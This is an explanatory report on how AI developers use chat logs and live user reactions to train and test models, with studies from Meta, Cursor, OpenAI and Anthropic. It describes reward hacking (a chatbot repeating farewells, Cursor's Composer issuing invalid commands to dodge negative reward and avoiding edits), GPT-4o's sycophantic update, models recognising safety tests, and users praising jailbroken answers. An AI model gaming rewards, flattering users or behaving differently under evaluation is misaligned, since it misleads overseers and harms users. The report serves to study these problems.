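| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to about 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The 9.7% increase is less certain. Meta assigned users at random but calculated the margin of error as if every prompt were independent, although one person can leave many hearts. Even on that assumption, the 9.7% increase only just reached statistical significance.

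The "bye" column shows a side effect. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the reward model gave high scores to farewells. The version with the most weight on Love sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to people who had typed gibberish. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. Otherwise, the most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones. Pleasing users can do more harm than these farewells did. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users.

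Meta's reward model was more successful as a forecasting tool. Meta used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts, and the scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in Love reactions seen in live tests. A developer with a reward model like this can reject an unpopular version before any user sees it, but building the reward model requires reactions from live users.

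The live trial's results are about hearts, so they don't show that people got better answers or came back more often. In separate data, people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in the second week, but the hearts may not have caused this.

### Rewrites based on follow-up messages

A message such as "add some statistics" gives the model an instruction it can act on, whereas a heart shows that someone liked an answer but not why. Jin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, found such messages in WildChat and had a model rewrite the unsatisfactory answers to follow the users' comments. They also had it summarise each person's earlier conversations as a "persona", such as someone who prefers short answers with figures.

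This produces a pair of answers, the rewrite y⁺ and the original y⁻. Training then uses direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. It maximises

log σ(β [log(π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻))])

Here π is the probability the model in training gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability a frozen copy of the starting model gives it. Both depend on the conversation so far and the persona. The function σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training responds to the difference. Training makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely than at the start. In the discount function example, the corrected line would be y⁺ and the faulty one y⁻, so this method would use the mistake that Tencent's formula leaves out.

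Many requests get no follow-up. For these, the researchers generated 64 answers and scored them with a reward model that took the persona into account. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed the pair.

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and had OpenAI's o3 model compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones. Before this training, Llama won 32.5% of the comparisons. Training on rewrites that used the follow-up messages raised this to 52.0%. Training on answers rewritten from scratch, without the follow-up messages, raised it to 46.3%, so about 70% of the improvement did not depend on what users said about the answers.

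The personas made a similarly modest difference. Training with persona-based rewards gave a win rate of 51.3%, against 47.9% with generic rewards. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of how well models follow instructions, the persona-based approach scored 77.9% and the generic one 77.0%, both far above the original model's 20.9%. In a small study, ten people preferred the trained models to the original in 73% to 74% of comparisons.

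Training on conversations from 1,268 people worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten. This favours having many users over a few, though 1,268 is still far fewer than ChatGPT has.

All of this used stored conversations. To avoid training Llama on ChatGPT's output, the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from Llama, so a user's complaint in the training data could follow an answer the user had never seen. They tested mathematics separately with simulated users who pointed out where a solution went wrong, and average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The researchers expect larger gains from a model that keeps learning from its own live conversations, but they did not build one.

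### Self-distillation from the user's next message

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to train a model on users' follow-up messages without generating a new answer. The method is a form of distillation, which usually means training one model on the outputs of another, but here the same model has both roles. It re-scores its old answer after seeing the user's next message, and training moves the model towards the new scores.

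In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they had asked for YES or NO only. Let x be the conversation before the answer, yᵢ the answer's i-th token and o the complaint. For each token, the method calculates

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

Aᵢ is the token's log-probability with the complaint in context minus its log-probability without it. The words after "YES" are less probable when the complaint is in context, so their Aᵢ is negative and training makes them less likely. Training makes any token with a positive Aᵢ more likely. If the programmer in the earlier example had written "you need to take the discount off", training would probably penalize the faulty part of the line and leave the rest almost unchanged.

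When the user's next message is unrelated to the answer, the two probabilities are nearly the same and the model learns little. For example, a user who receives a draft email and then asks for 27 × 4 has hardly any effect on training.

The researchers used 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained implicit feedback, then repeated the training with 14,000 chosen at random. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba:

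| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (following instructions) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following exact instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Arena-Hard (mathematics and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small but appear on every test when the conversations contain useful feedback. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved much more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but became slightly worse at mathematics and coding. Training it to imitate the stored answers instead reduced its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. The answers were poor examples to copy, and the logs were useful because of what people wrote in response to them.

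The people in those conversations had been using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, yet their comments helped to improve Qwen3-8B, a later model, so a developer can learn something from users of an older model. Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether a model could adapt to one person's preferences. After 50 interactions, the adapted model beat the original in over 85% of comparisons. Other language models simulated the users in that test, so the effect has yet to be shown with real people.

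A single follow-up message can contain requests that should affect the model differently. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) split each message into parts before applying self-distillation. A factual correction changes the model's default behaviour, a request for a kitchen analogy teaches it an optional refinement to use where it fits, and an unrelated request for a poem produces no update. This could prevent one person's taste in analogies from changing everyone's answers. The method also worked from stored logs.

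Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, already trains a commercial coding model with a similar technique, but without users' messages. It inserts a short hint at the point where the model went wrong, such as a list of available tools after the model tried to use one that doesn't exist, and then trains the model to behave as if it had seen the hint. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the trainers construct these hints themselves.

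### Coding tools that retrain within hours

Cursor has also gone further than most developers in training on live users. Its Tab model suggests the next edit while a programmer types, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer will accept, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

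0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Under this simplified reward, the faulty discount line would earn the full 0.75 because the programmer pressed Tab before correcting it. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of a suggestion.

Cursor trains the model to favour suggestions that earn a high reward. It adjusts the model's weights in the direction given by the average of R(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s), where s is the state of the code, a is the suggestion, R is the reward, π(a | s) is the probability that the model makes that suggestion, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. This average is correct only if the suggestions came from the version being updated. Each update makes the earlier data slightly out of date, so Cursor has to release the new version and collect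 fresh reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so programmers got about as much help as before with fewer interruptions.

Cursor later applied the same idea to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the cycle. Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then tests the updated model for serious declines and releases it if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

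In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses came 10.3% faster. Unlike a count of accepted lines, a measure of whether edits remain would detect the discount error. Cursor published these figures without sample sizes or margins of error.

Reward hacking also occurred in the live system. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, and the model began to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those commands as failures. Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

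Most of Composer's training still happens in simulated coding environments. Cursor also uses live data because users are much harder to simulate than computers. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark, compared with 44.2% for Composer 1.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) credits further pre-training and reinforcement learning in general for Composer 2's improvement over the open model it was built on. The A/B results for Composer 1.5, which showed gains of a few percent, are better evidence of what live users contribute.

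### Failures as new exercises

A developer can also turn a user's problem into an exercise that needs no further user involvement. For the discount function, engineers could restore the code to its state before the mistake and add a test to check that a $100 item with 20% off costs $80. A model could then attempt the task thousands of times during training and earn a reward whenever its code passed the test.

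Some training exercises don't start from a user's problem. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it well enough to pass the original tests. GitHub used an automatic grader to train the Copilot model that suggests edits, which let it use large amounts of unlabelled code.

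These exercises include the code but not a user who changes their mind or explains a request badly. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) tries to add that user. The researchers used SWE-Chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents, to build simulated users with different habits. The simulated users discussed programming problems with the model being trained, and the conversations became training tasks. The researchers adjusted the difficulty by comparing that model with a stronger one. Their method had the best average score among those compared, for models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. They could then generate more tasks without recording more programmers.

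## How much usage data adds, and what limits it

Training on users' reactions could create a self-reinforcing loop in which conversations supply data, the data improves the model, and the better model attracts more users. If this loop were strong, the developer with the most users would keep pulling further ahead, and a developer that withheld its models would fall behind.

The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright call this data-enabled learning. In *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage*, they argue that executives and investors usually overestimate the advantage it brings. The advantage may be small because users leave few records that the developer can train on, because those records improve the model only slightly, or because people choose a chatbot for reasons other than the quality of its model. ChatGPT, for example, drew far more people than OpenAI's API had, although the underlying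 models had barely changed.

### When data gives a lasting lead

Hagiu and Wright (2020), in *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage*, modelled an established firm and a new entrant that compete on price and have equal costs. Customers value firm i's product at

sᵢ + fᵢ(min{Nᵢ, N̄ᵢ})

Here sᵢ is what the product would be worth without any customer data, Nᵢ is the number of periods in which the firm has served customers, and fᵢ is the value it has added by learning from them. N̄ᵢ is the point at which the firm can learn nothing more that is useful. Once both firms have reached that point, the one with the higher total wins every customer.

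Suppose the established firm's product is worth $10 without customer data and learning can add $3, while the entrant's is worth $12 and learning can add $2. The entrant wins, even if its rival has far more data, because its product can reach $14 and the rival's only $13. The entrant may have to sell below cost while it is still learning. A firm with more left to learn can afford larger discounts, because each new customer is worth more to it. For an AI developer, the product's value without customer data would include everything the developer gets from pre-training, chips and research, so a better base model could outweigh a rival's larger audience.

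The lead also depends on how quickly the returns to data diminish. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model's error rate is 20% with one unit of usage data and is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power of −0.1.

| Usage data | Error rate | Improvement on the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 20.0% | |
| 10 units | 15.9% | 4.1 points |
| 100 units | 12.6% | 3.3 points |
| 1,000 units | 10.0% | 2.6 points |

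Each tenfold increase in data cuts the error rate by 21% (a factor of 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79). Halving the error rate takes about a thousand times as much data. ChatGPT has roughly 30 times as many weekly users as Anthropic has customers. If usage data grew in proportion to these counts and everything else were equal, ChatGPT would have 29% fewer errors on this curve. Customers might well notice that, but a rival could make up the difference in other ways, such as by selecting its data as strictly as Tencent did for its code-completion tool.

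Data keeps its value for longer when rare cases matter. In *Is knowledge power?*, Hagiu and Wright contrast smart thermostats, which soon learn when a household likes the heating on, with driver-assistance systems, where the last fraction of a percent in accuracy can save lives. But reaching that last fraction by collecting more data of every kind can be impractically slow. On the invented curve, cutting errors from 10% to 1% would take ten billion times as much data, so a developer would do better to look for the rare cases directly.

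Usage data also goes out of date. Complaints about sums that a 2023 model got wrong are little use once its successor gets them right. But comments on older models can still help train a newer one to answer the way people like, as the experiments with old ChatGPT conversations showed. Cursor's method, by contrast, needs reactions to the current version within hours.

Some learning helps only the person who supplied the data. If a chatbot remembers that someone prefers metric units, that person has a reason to stay, but other customers gain nothing. Hagiu and Wright conclude that a firm can most easily defend its position when it learns both about each customer and from all of them together.

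### Why ratings and comments mislead

Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot and 80% of them are satisfied. Only 1% of the satisfied users leave a rating, compared with 3% of the dissatisfied ones. The developer receives 80 positive ratings and 60 negative ones, so 57% are positive. With a hundred times as many users, it would receive a hundred times as many ratings, but 57% would still be positive.

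The developer could still use ratings to compare two versions if people's rating habits stayed the same. But suppose a new version is more flattering and less accurate. Satisfaction falls to 75%, while satisfied users become twice as likely as before to leave a rating. The developer receives 150 positive ratings and 75 negative ones, so the positive share rises to 67% and the worse version looks better.

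More people comment during a conversation than leave ratings, but their comments are harder to interpret. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection from a website where people compare models. The researchers labelled the user messages in 109 conversations by hand. More than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback, and little of it was positive. GPT-4o-mini, given the same task, found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

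Praise was a poor guide to quality. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Many of those in LMSYS-Chat-1M came from people trying to get a model to break its safety rules, who encouraged it when it did. A developer that rewarded every praised answer would also reward some that broke those rules.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether complaints could improve two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, wrote new answers to 20,000 requests for each training set. For one set, it could see the user's complaint about the original answer. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests from real users. These are the results for WildChat.

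| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, with the complaint visible | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o-mini the complaints produced the best training data for short questions and the worst for long ones, where Vicuna fell below its original score. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the person wants, so a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow those requests less closely. Most of Mistral's improvement came from imitating a stronger model, which required users' requests but not their reactions.

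Complaints can also help with harder tasks. Kleine Buening and colleagues obtained small gains on several tests from WildChat, using the complaint only to re-score the original answer. The benefit seems to depend heavily on how a developer selects and applies the feedback.

### When the user cannot see the mistake

People can also be sincerely wrong about whether a model has done what they asked. A programmer can test code by running it, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together usually can't check the answer.

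In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when a model keeps learning from such reactions. A very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, worked through 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online store. Each night, Kongsilp trained it on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp did 127 runs in all, some covering a simulated year.

When the judge used the store's own score for each purchase, the model's result on a separate exam rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. But when the model judged its own work after hearing from the customer, its average score peaked at 52 around day 6, fell to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5.

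Kongsilp also built a judge that read only the customers' reactions. One version scored polite thanks as approval. For example, it gave full marks when a customer thanked the model for trying but left without the shoes they had asked for. Three of the five runs with this version collapsed after the first night's training.

A later version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict. Four of its five runs stayed close to the best score for two weeks. But clear approval was so rare that the model learned from only about two attempts a day. By day 60, the scores of those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, for unknown reasons.

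In a second test, the model handled customer service. Reading the customers correctly was not enough to judge its work, because the simulated customers couldn't see the database that recorded whether it had done its job. They often thanked it after a failure, and 80% of the conversations that the judge accepted were failures. A larger model, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed 23% of exam tasks before training and 4% after. Training it on true outcomes instead also lowered its overall score, to 13%. About three quarters of that training concerned airline bookings, and the model improved at those but got worse at other work.

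The customers in these experiments were simulated and the models were tiny. In the store, the model mostly learned to complete a purchase, not to choose better products. A commercial developer would also test each version before releasing it. But even a much larger model cannot learn anything from a customer's reaction that the customer didn't know.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the chatbot markedly more sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the company's fullest account of what went wrong.

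OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models with several rewards at once, based on factors such as whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

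An invented example shows how a change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main reward is 1.0 for an honest answer and 0.6 for a flattering one, while user ratings are 0.5 and 0.8. If the main reward counts for 90% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.95 to 0.62. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.70, and training moves the model towards flattery.

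OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had not specifically flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its release process. The company gave more weight to the favourable user data than to its testers' impressions. But the A/B test relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so it was likely to favour the same answers as the new reward.

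The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned an early trial for volunteers, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and said it would announce even subtle updates. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had said the company focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI still considered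 ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

### What developers may keep and train on

Privacy settings and contracts prevent developers from training on many conversations. Until August 2025, Anthropic did not train its models on consumers' chats. It then told users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to decide by 28 September whether to allow this, according to Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic would train on the chats and coding sessions of anyone who did not opt out and keep them for five years, whereas it had previously deleted most conversations within 30 days. The company said the data would improve skills such as coding, analysis and reasoning, and make its detection of harmful content more accurate.

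OpenAI and Google also trained on consumers' chats in 2025 unless people changed a setting. AI companies generally don't train on business customers' data by default. Anthropic's new terms did not apply to its business, government and education products or to its API, and OpenAI also exempted business customers. Anthropic says it has never trained on business data without explicit permission, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026).

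The customers who pay the most may therefore supply the least training data. A bank could spend $10 million a year on Claude and contribute no conversations, while a student on a free plan contributes every chat unless they opt out.

Developers also cannot train on records they do not keep. Many regulated businesses want zero data retention, under which the developer analyses prompts and answers and then discards them. In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering this for its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and began storing their prompts and answers for 30 days. It said it needed the records to detect misuse spread across several sessions and accounts, and would not train on them.

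Some businesses couldn't use the models on those terms because they would have had to notify their customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules about sensitive material. According to Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, Anthropic came to regard the policy as a business risk, especially if competitors offered zero retention, and OpenAI announced its own version in August. Anthropic's prospectus also discusses the problem, and Mowshowitz lists it among the reasons for the company's weaker third quarter.

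TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reports that Anthropic restored zero retention on Fable for eligible customers in September as an interim measure. On 23 November, it began rolling out a longer-term arrangement. Customers must still keep the records for 30 days, but they can store them in their own cloud accounts and hold the encryption keys. Metz explains in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that software scans the records for signs of attack and alerts both the customer and Anthropic, which cannot read the conversations. OpenAI is testing a system that would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its models process them. If such systems spread, developers will have even less chance to learn from the text of business conversations.

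### What can replace usage data

Developers can get much of what they need without usage data. They can pay experts to write and judge answers, which is especially useful where ordinary users can't recognise a mistake. They can have a strong model generate examples, as Liu and colleagues did. In mathematics and programming, they can check answers automatically.

These substitutes have different limits. Experts are expensive, and their requests may not resemble the public's. A model that learns from another model's answers can pick up the other model's mistakes. Automatic checks work only where a computer can test for success, which excludes much of what people want from an essay or a difficult conversation.

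Substitutes have weakened data advantages before. Hagiu and Wright give the example of speech recognition software, which once had to learn each user's voice. Developers later trained it on existing collections of speech until it needed little or no training from a new user, and many companies could then offer it.

Even a huge collection can lack the right kind of data. The start-up x.ai, unrelated to Elon Musk's company, built an assistant that arranged meetings by email. Its founder argued that Google's email and calendar records were no threat, because they contained no negotiations between a person and a software agent. The company had to send the agent's messages to people to learn how they would reply.

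Anthropic is the clearest case of a strong developer that relied little on this kind of data. Before August 2025, it didn't train on consumers' chats and had far fewer users than OpenAI, yet Claude was competing with the best models. Anthropic still had customers who could report problems and employees who used the model. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, before its app had a mass audience, and R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 on many mathematics and programming tests. DeepSeek had trained R1 largely on problems whose answers a computer could check.

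These cases make it unlikely that a developer needs a huge store of public conversations to reach the frontier, but the data can still help. Anthropic changed its consumer terms despite the risk to its reputation for privacy, presumably because it expected better models. The few-percent gains that Cursor reported from live users are also worth having when rivals are close.

### How rivals learn from a released model

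Public release also lets competitors collect the model's answers and train their own models on them, a process called distillation that can be cheap. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 20,000 answers from GPT-4o-mini and about two hours on one chip raised Mistral's WildBench score from −19 to 56. Mistral was much weaker than GPT-4o-mini, and a rival already near the frontier would probably gain less.

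OpenAI forbids using its models' outputs to train competing models, and has accused DeepSeek of doing so. DeepSeek's researchers told reviewers at the journal *Nature* in 2025 that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train R1's base model included text written by AI. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Critics replied that leading AI companies had themselves trained on other people's work without permission. Outsiders can't tell how much any of these companies gained, because they can't inspect the training data.

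Developers can make copying harder by blocking suspicious accounts or showing less of how a model reaches its answers. OpenAI does not reveal the full reasoning that its models produce before they answer, partly to keep competitors from training on it. But customers need to see the answers, and those answers can reflect much of what the developer learned from its users. If OpenAI used millions of complaints to improve ChatGPT's summaries, a rival could train on the summaries without seeing the complaints.

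## What wide use reveals that testing does not

A developer can learn from users' conversations with a model even if it never trains on them, because they show how the model behaves outside the company's own tests. They can reveal mistakes the model makes too rarely for a test to catch, misuse by people who deliberately break the developer's rules, and sometimes a capability that nobody at the company had measured. They also show whether the model is good at the work people bring to it, which a high exam score does not guarantee.

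### Rare failures and the number of trials

Suppose a chatbot translates medicine leaflets correctly except once in a million requests, when it turns 5 mg into 50 mg. If every request has the same independent chance p of failure, then (1 − p)^N is the chance that N requests all go well. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at one in a million, the numbers come out like this:

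| Requests | Failures expected | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 3 million | 3 | 95% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Practically 100% |

If a model gives a wrong dose once in a million requests, a developer that ran 100,000 tests would probably see no wrong doses and release the model in good faith. A billion requests from the public would then produce about a thousand. Real test sets are often much smaller. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that they usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in public use handle billions a day.

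But the developer learns of a failure only if someone notices and reports it. If q is the chance of that, pq replaces p in the formula. Suppose one wrong dose in 10,000 leads to a report. A billion requests then give the developer a 9.5% chance of hearing about the fault, the same as 100,000 tests in which someone checks every answer. For the leaflet, q is probably very low, because people who need a translation can't compare it with the original. Wide use is therefore much better at exposing obvious failures than hidden ones.

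Developers can also estimate some rare risks without a billion users. The chance of a harmful answer varies from request to request, and a few requests carry most of the risk. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, measured this chance for each request, including requests the model had refused when asked once. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows in a regular way as the number of requests increases.

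Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests draws a harmful answer once in 10^6 attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10^4. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the observed pattern, it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in requests. The riskiest of 10,000 requests would then draw a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60.

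When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer but too rough to estimate how many people a fault would affect. The method also assumes that test requests resemble the ones people will send. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) proposes a different shortcut for a single request. This technique alters the model to make harmful answers more common, then uses a statistical method called importance sampling to estimate how often the unaltered model would give them.

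### Why a model can pass its tests and fail in use

Real requests differ from test questions. In 2022, OpenAI criticized academic safety tests for often using multiple-choice questions and prompts in a style its customers seldom used. Some tests covered only a narrow problem, such as gender bias about occupations, while others combined many different harms into a single measure called toxicity. A model could do well on all of these tests and still ignore a customer's instruction to avoid a dangerous subject.

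Hostile users also adapt. A test usually contains a fixed list of attacks, but an attacker who fails can rephrase the request and try again, so the average risk across ordinary requests understates a determined attacker's chances of success. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that used AI agents to check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, to rewrite it until it went undetected. That group was evading security software, but Anthropic reports that persistent attackers also keep testing Claude's safeguards.

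An agent has more chances to make an error on a long task. If it has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, it will go wrong at least once in about 10% of ten-step tasks and 95% of 300-step tasks. The chance of error at each step may also rise as the task goes on. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs.

Finally, a model may recognise a test and behave differently. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its work came from tests or real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions.

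A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In 26.8% of runs on tests for scheming, or the covert pursuit of its own aims, GPT-5.2 raised the possibility in its reasoning that someone was evaluating its behaviour. It did so in 1.2% of runs on tests for reward hacking and in none of the tests of programming and mathematics. The problem therefore seems to be worst in the tests that matter most for safety.

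### Finding patterns without reading every conversation

AI companies have too many conversations for staff to read, and many contain private information. Anthropic built a system called Clio to find patterns in them automatically (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). A language model first summarises what each person wanted, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any whose descriptions still contain private information. Analysing 100,000 conversations this way cost about $49.

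The team tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose subjects they already knew, and it assigned 94% to the right category. When they checked 5,000 real conversations, they found no private information in the final descriptions. But they did not claim a mathematical guarantee of privacy, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract private information from Clio's output.

Clio helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing spam, which Anthropic banned. The accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless by itself, so the abuse was visible only across many conversations. For safety investigations like this one, Anthropic turns off the minimum group size and lets a few authorised employees trace results to individual accounts.

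Anthropic also used Clio to check its classifiers, the automatic filters that flag harmful conversations. The classifiers had flagged only 60% of a group of requests for extremely violent and sexual novels, and 31% of a group of role-plays without limits on sensitive themes. These percentages are rough estimates of q for automatic detection, although the researchers used another model to decide what was harmful. Claude may still have refused in some of the unflagged conversations.

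The same filters wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, probably because CVs contain so many personal details. They also flagged combat statistics for *Dungeons & Dragons*. Such false alarms can make a product worse for honest users, and a company that tests its filters only on dangerous requests won't find them.

A pattern has to recur before Clio can find it. *CLIOPATRA* gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum group size. At that setting, a pattern would have to appear about once in every 20,000 conversations to show up in a sample of a million. Turning off the minimum is of limited help because Clio works by grouping similar conversations. Tamkin and colleagues warn that it will not identify an isolated case of extreme misuse.

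### The misuse OpenAI feared and the misuse it found

OpenAI began studying malicious uses of AI well before it had customers. It paid particular attention to influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, and worked with outside experts to demonstrate how language models could help with them. After opening its API in June 2020, it designed its rules and detection tools mainly to address the dangers this research had identified, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex, its programming model. It also limited the length of GPT-3's answers, because people running earlier influence operations had written long misleading texts by hand.

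OpenAI caught hundreds of people and groups misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. Some advertised dubious medical products, and others acted out racist fantasies. In a pilot study of longer texts, OpenAI also found that length limits had hardly any effect on how often people broke its rules. It came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading content might be the greater danger.

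OpenAI changed its rules and detection methods as new cases came in. It built classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm, and also used them to filter training text for later models. The company admitted that it had sometimes responded slowly because it had no clear policy on the behaviour.

OpenAI did not give figures for each type of misuse, and it had a commercial interest in presenting public access as instructive. Spammers are also easier to catch than careful propagandists, so influence operations may have been more common than its cases suggest. Even so, these cases support the view that a developer needs outsiders to discover misuse, though perhaps not the whole public. OpenAI had only recently ended its waiting list when it published these lessons, so it had learned many of them while still choosing its customers.

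Anthropic's later report *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers many more cases. It analyses 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 560 had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, and 54 had used it to help move deeper into a network they had already entered. The share Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

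Among attackers who used Claude, the least skilled used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Security teams had often judged attackers by the number of techniques they used, but AI has made that number a poor guide. Anthropic could hardly have discovered this by testing Claude, because the finding is about the people who use it.

The 832 accounts include only those for which Anthropic had enough detail, and the company can't count attackers it never noticed. If it became better at detecting serious attackers during the year, the share of risky accounts would have risen even if the attackers had not changed. Anthropic relies on tips from intelligence partners and public information as well as its own detection tools and enforcement staff, according to its *Threat Intelligence*.

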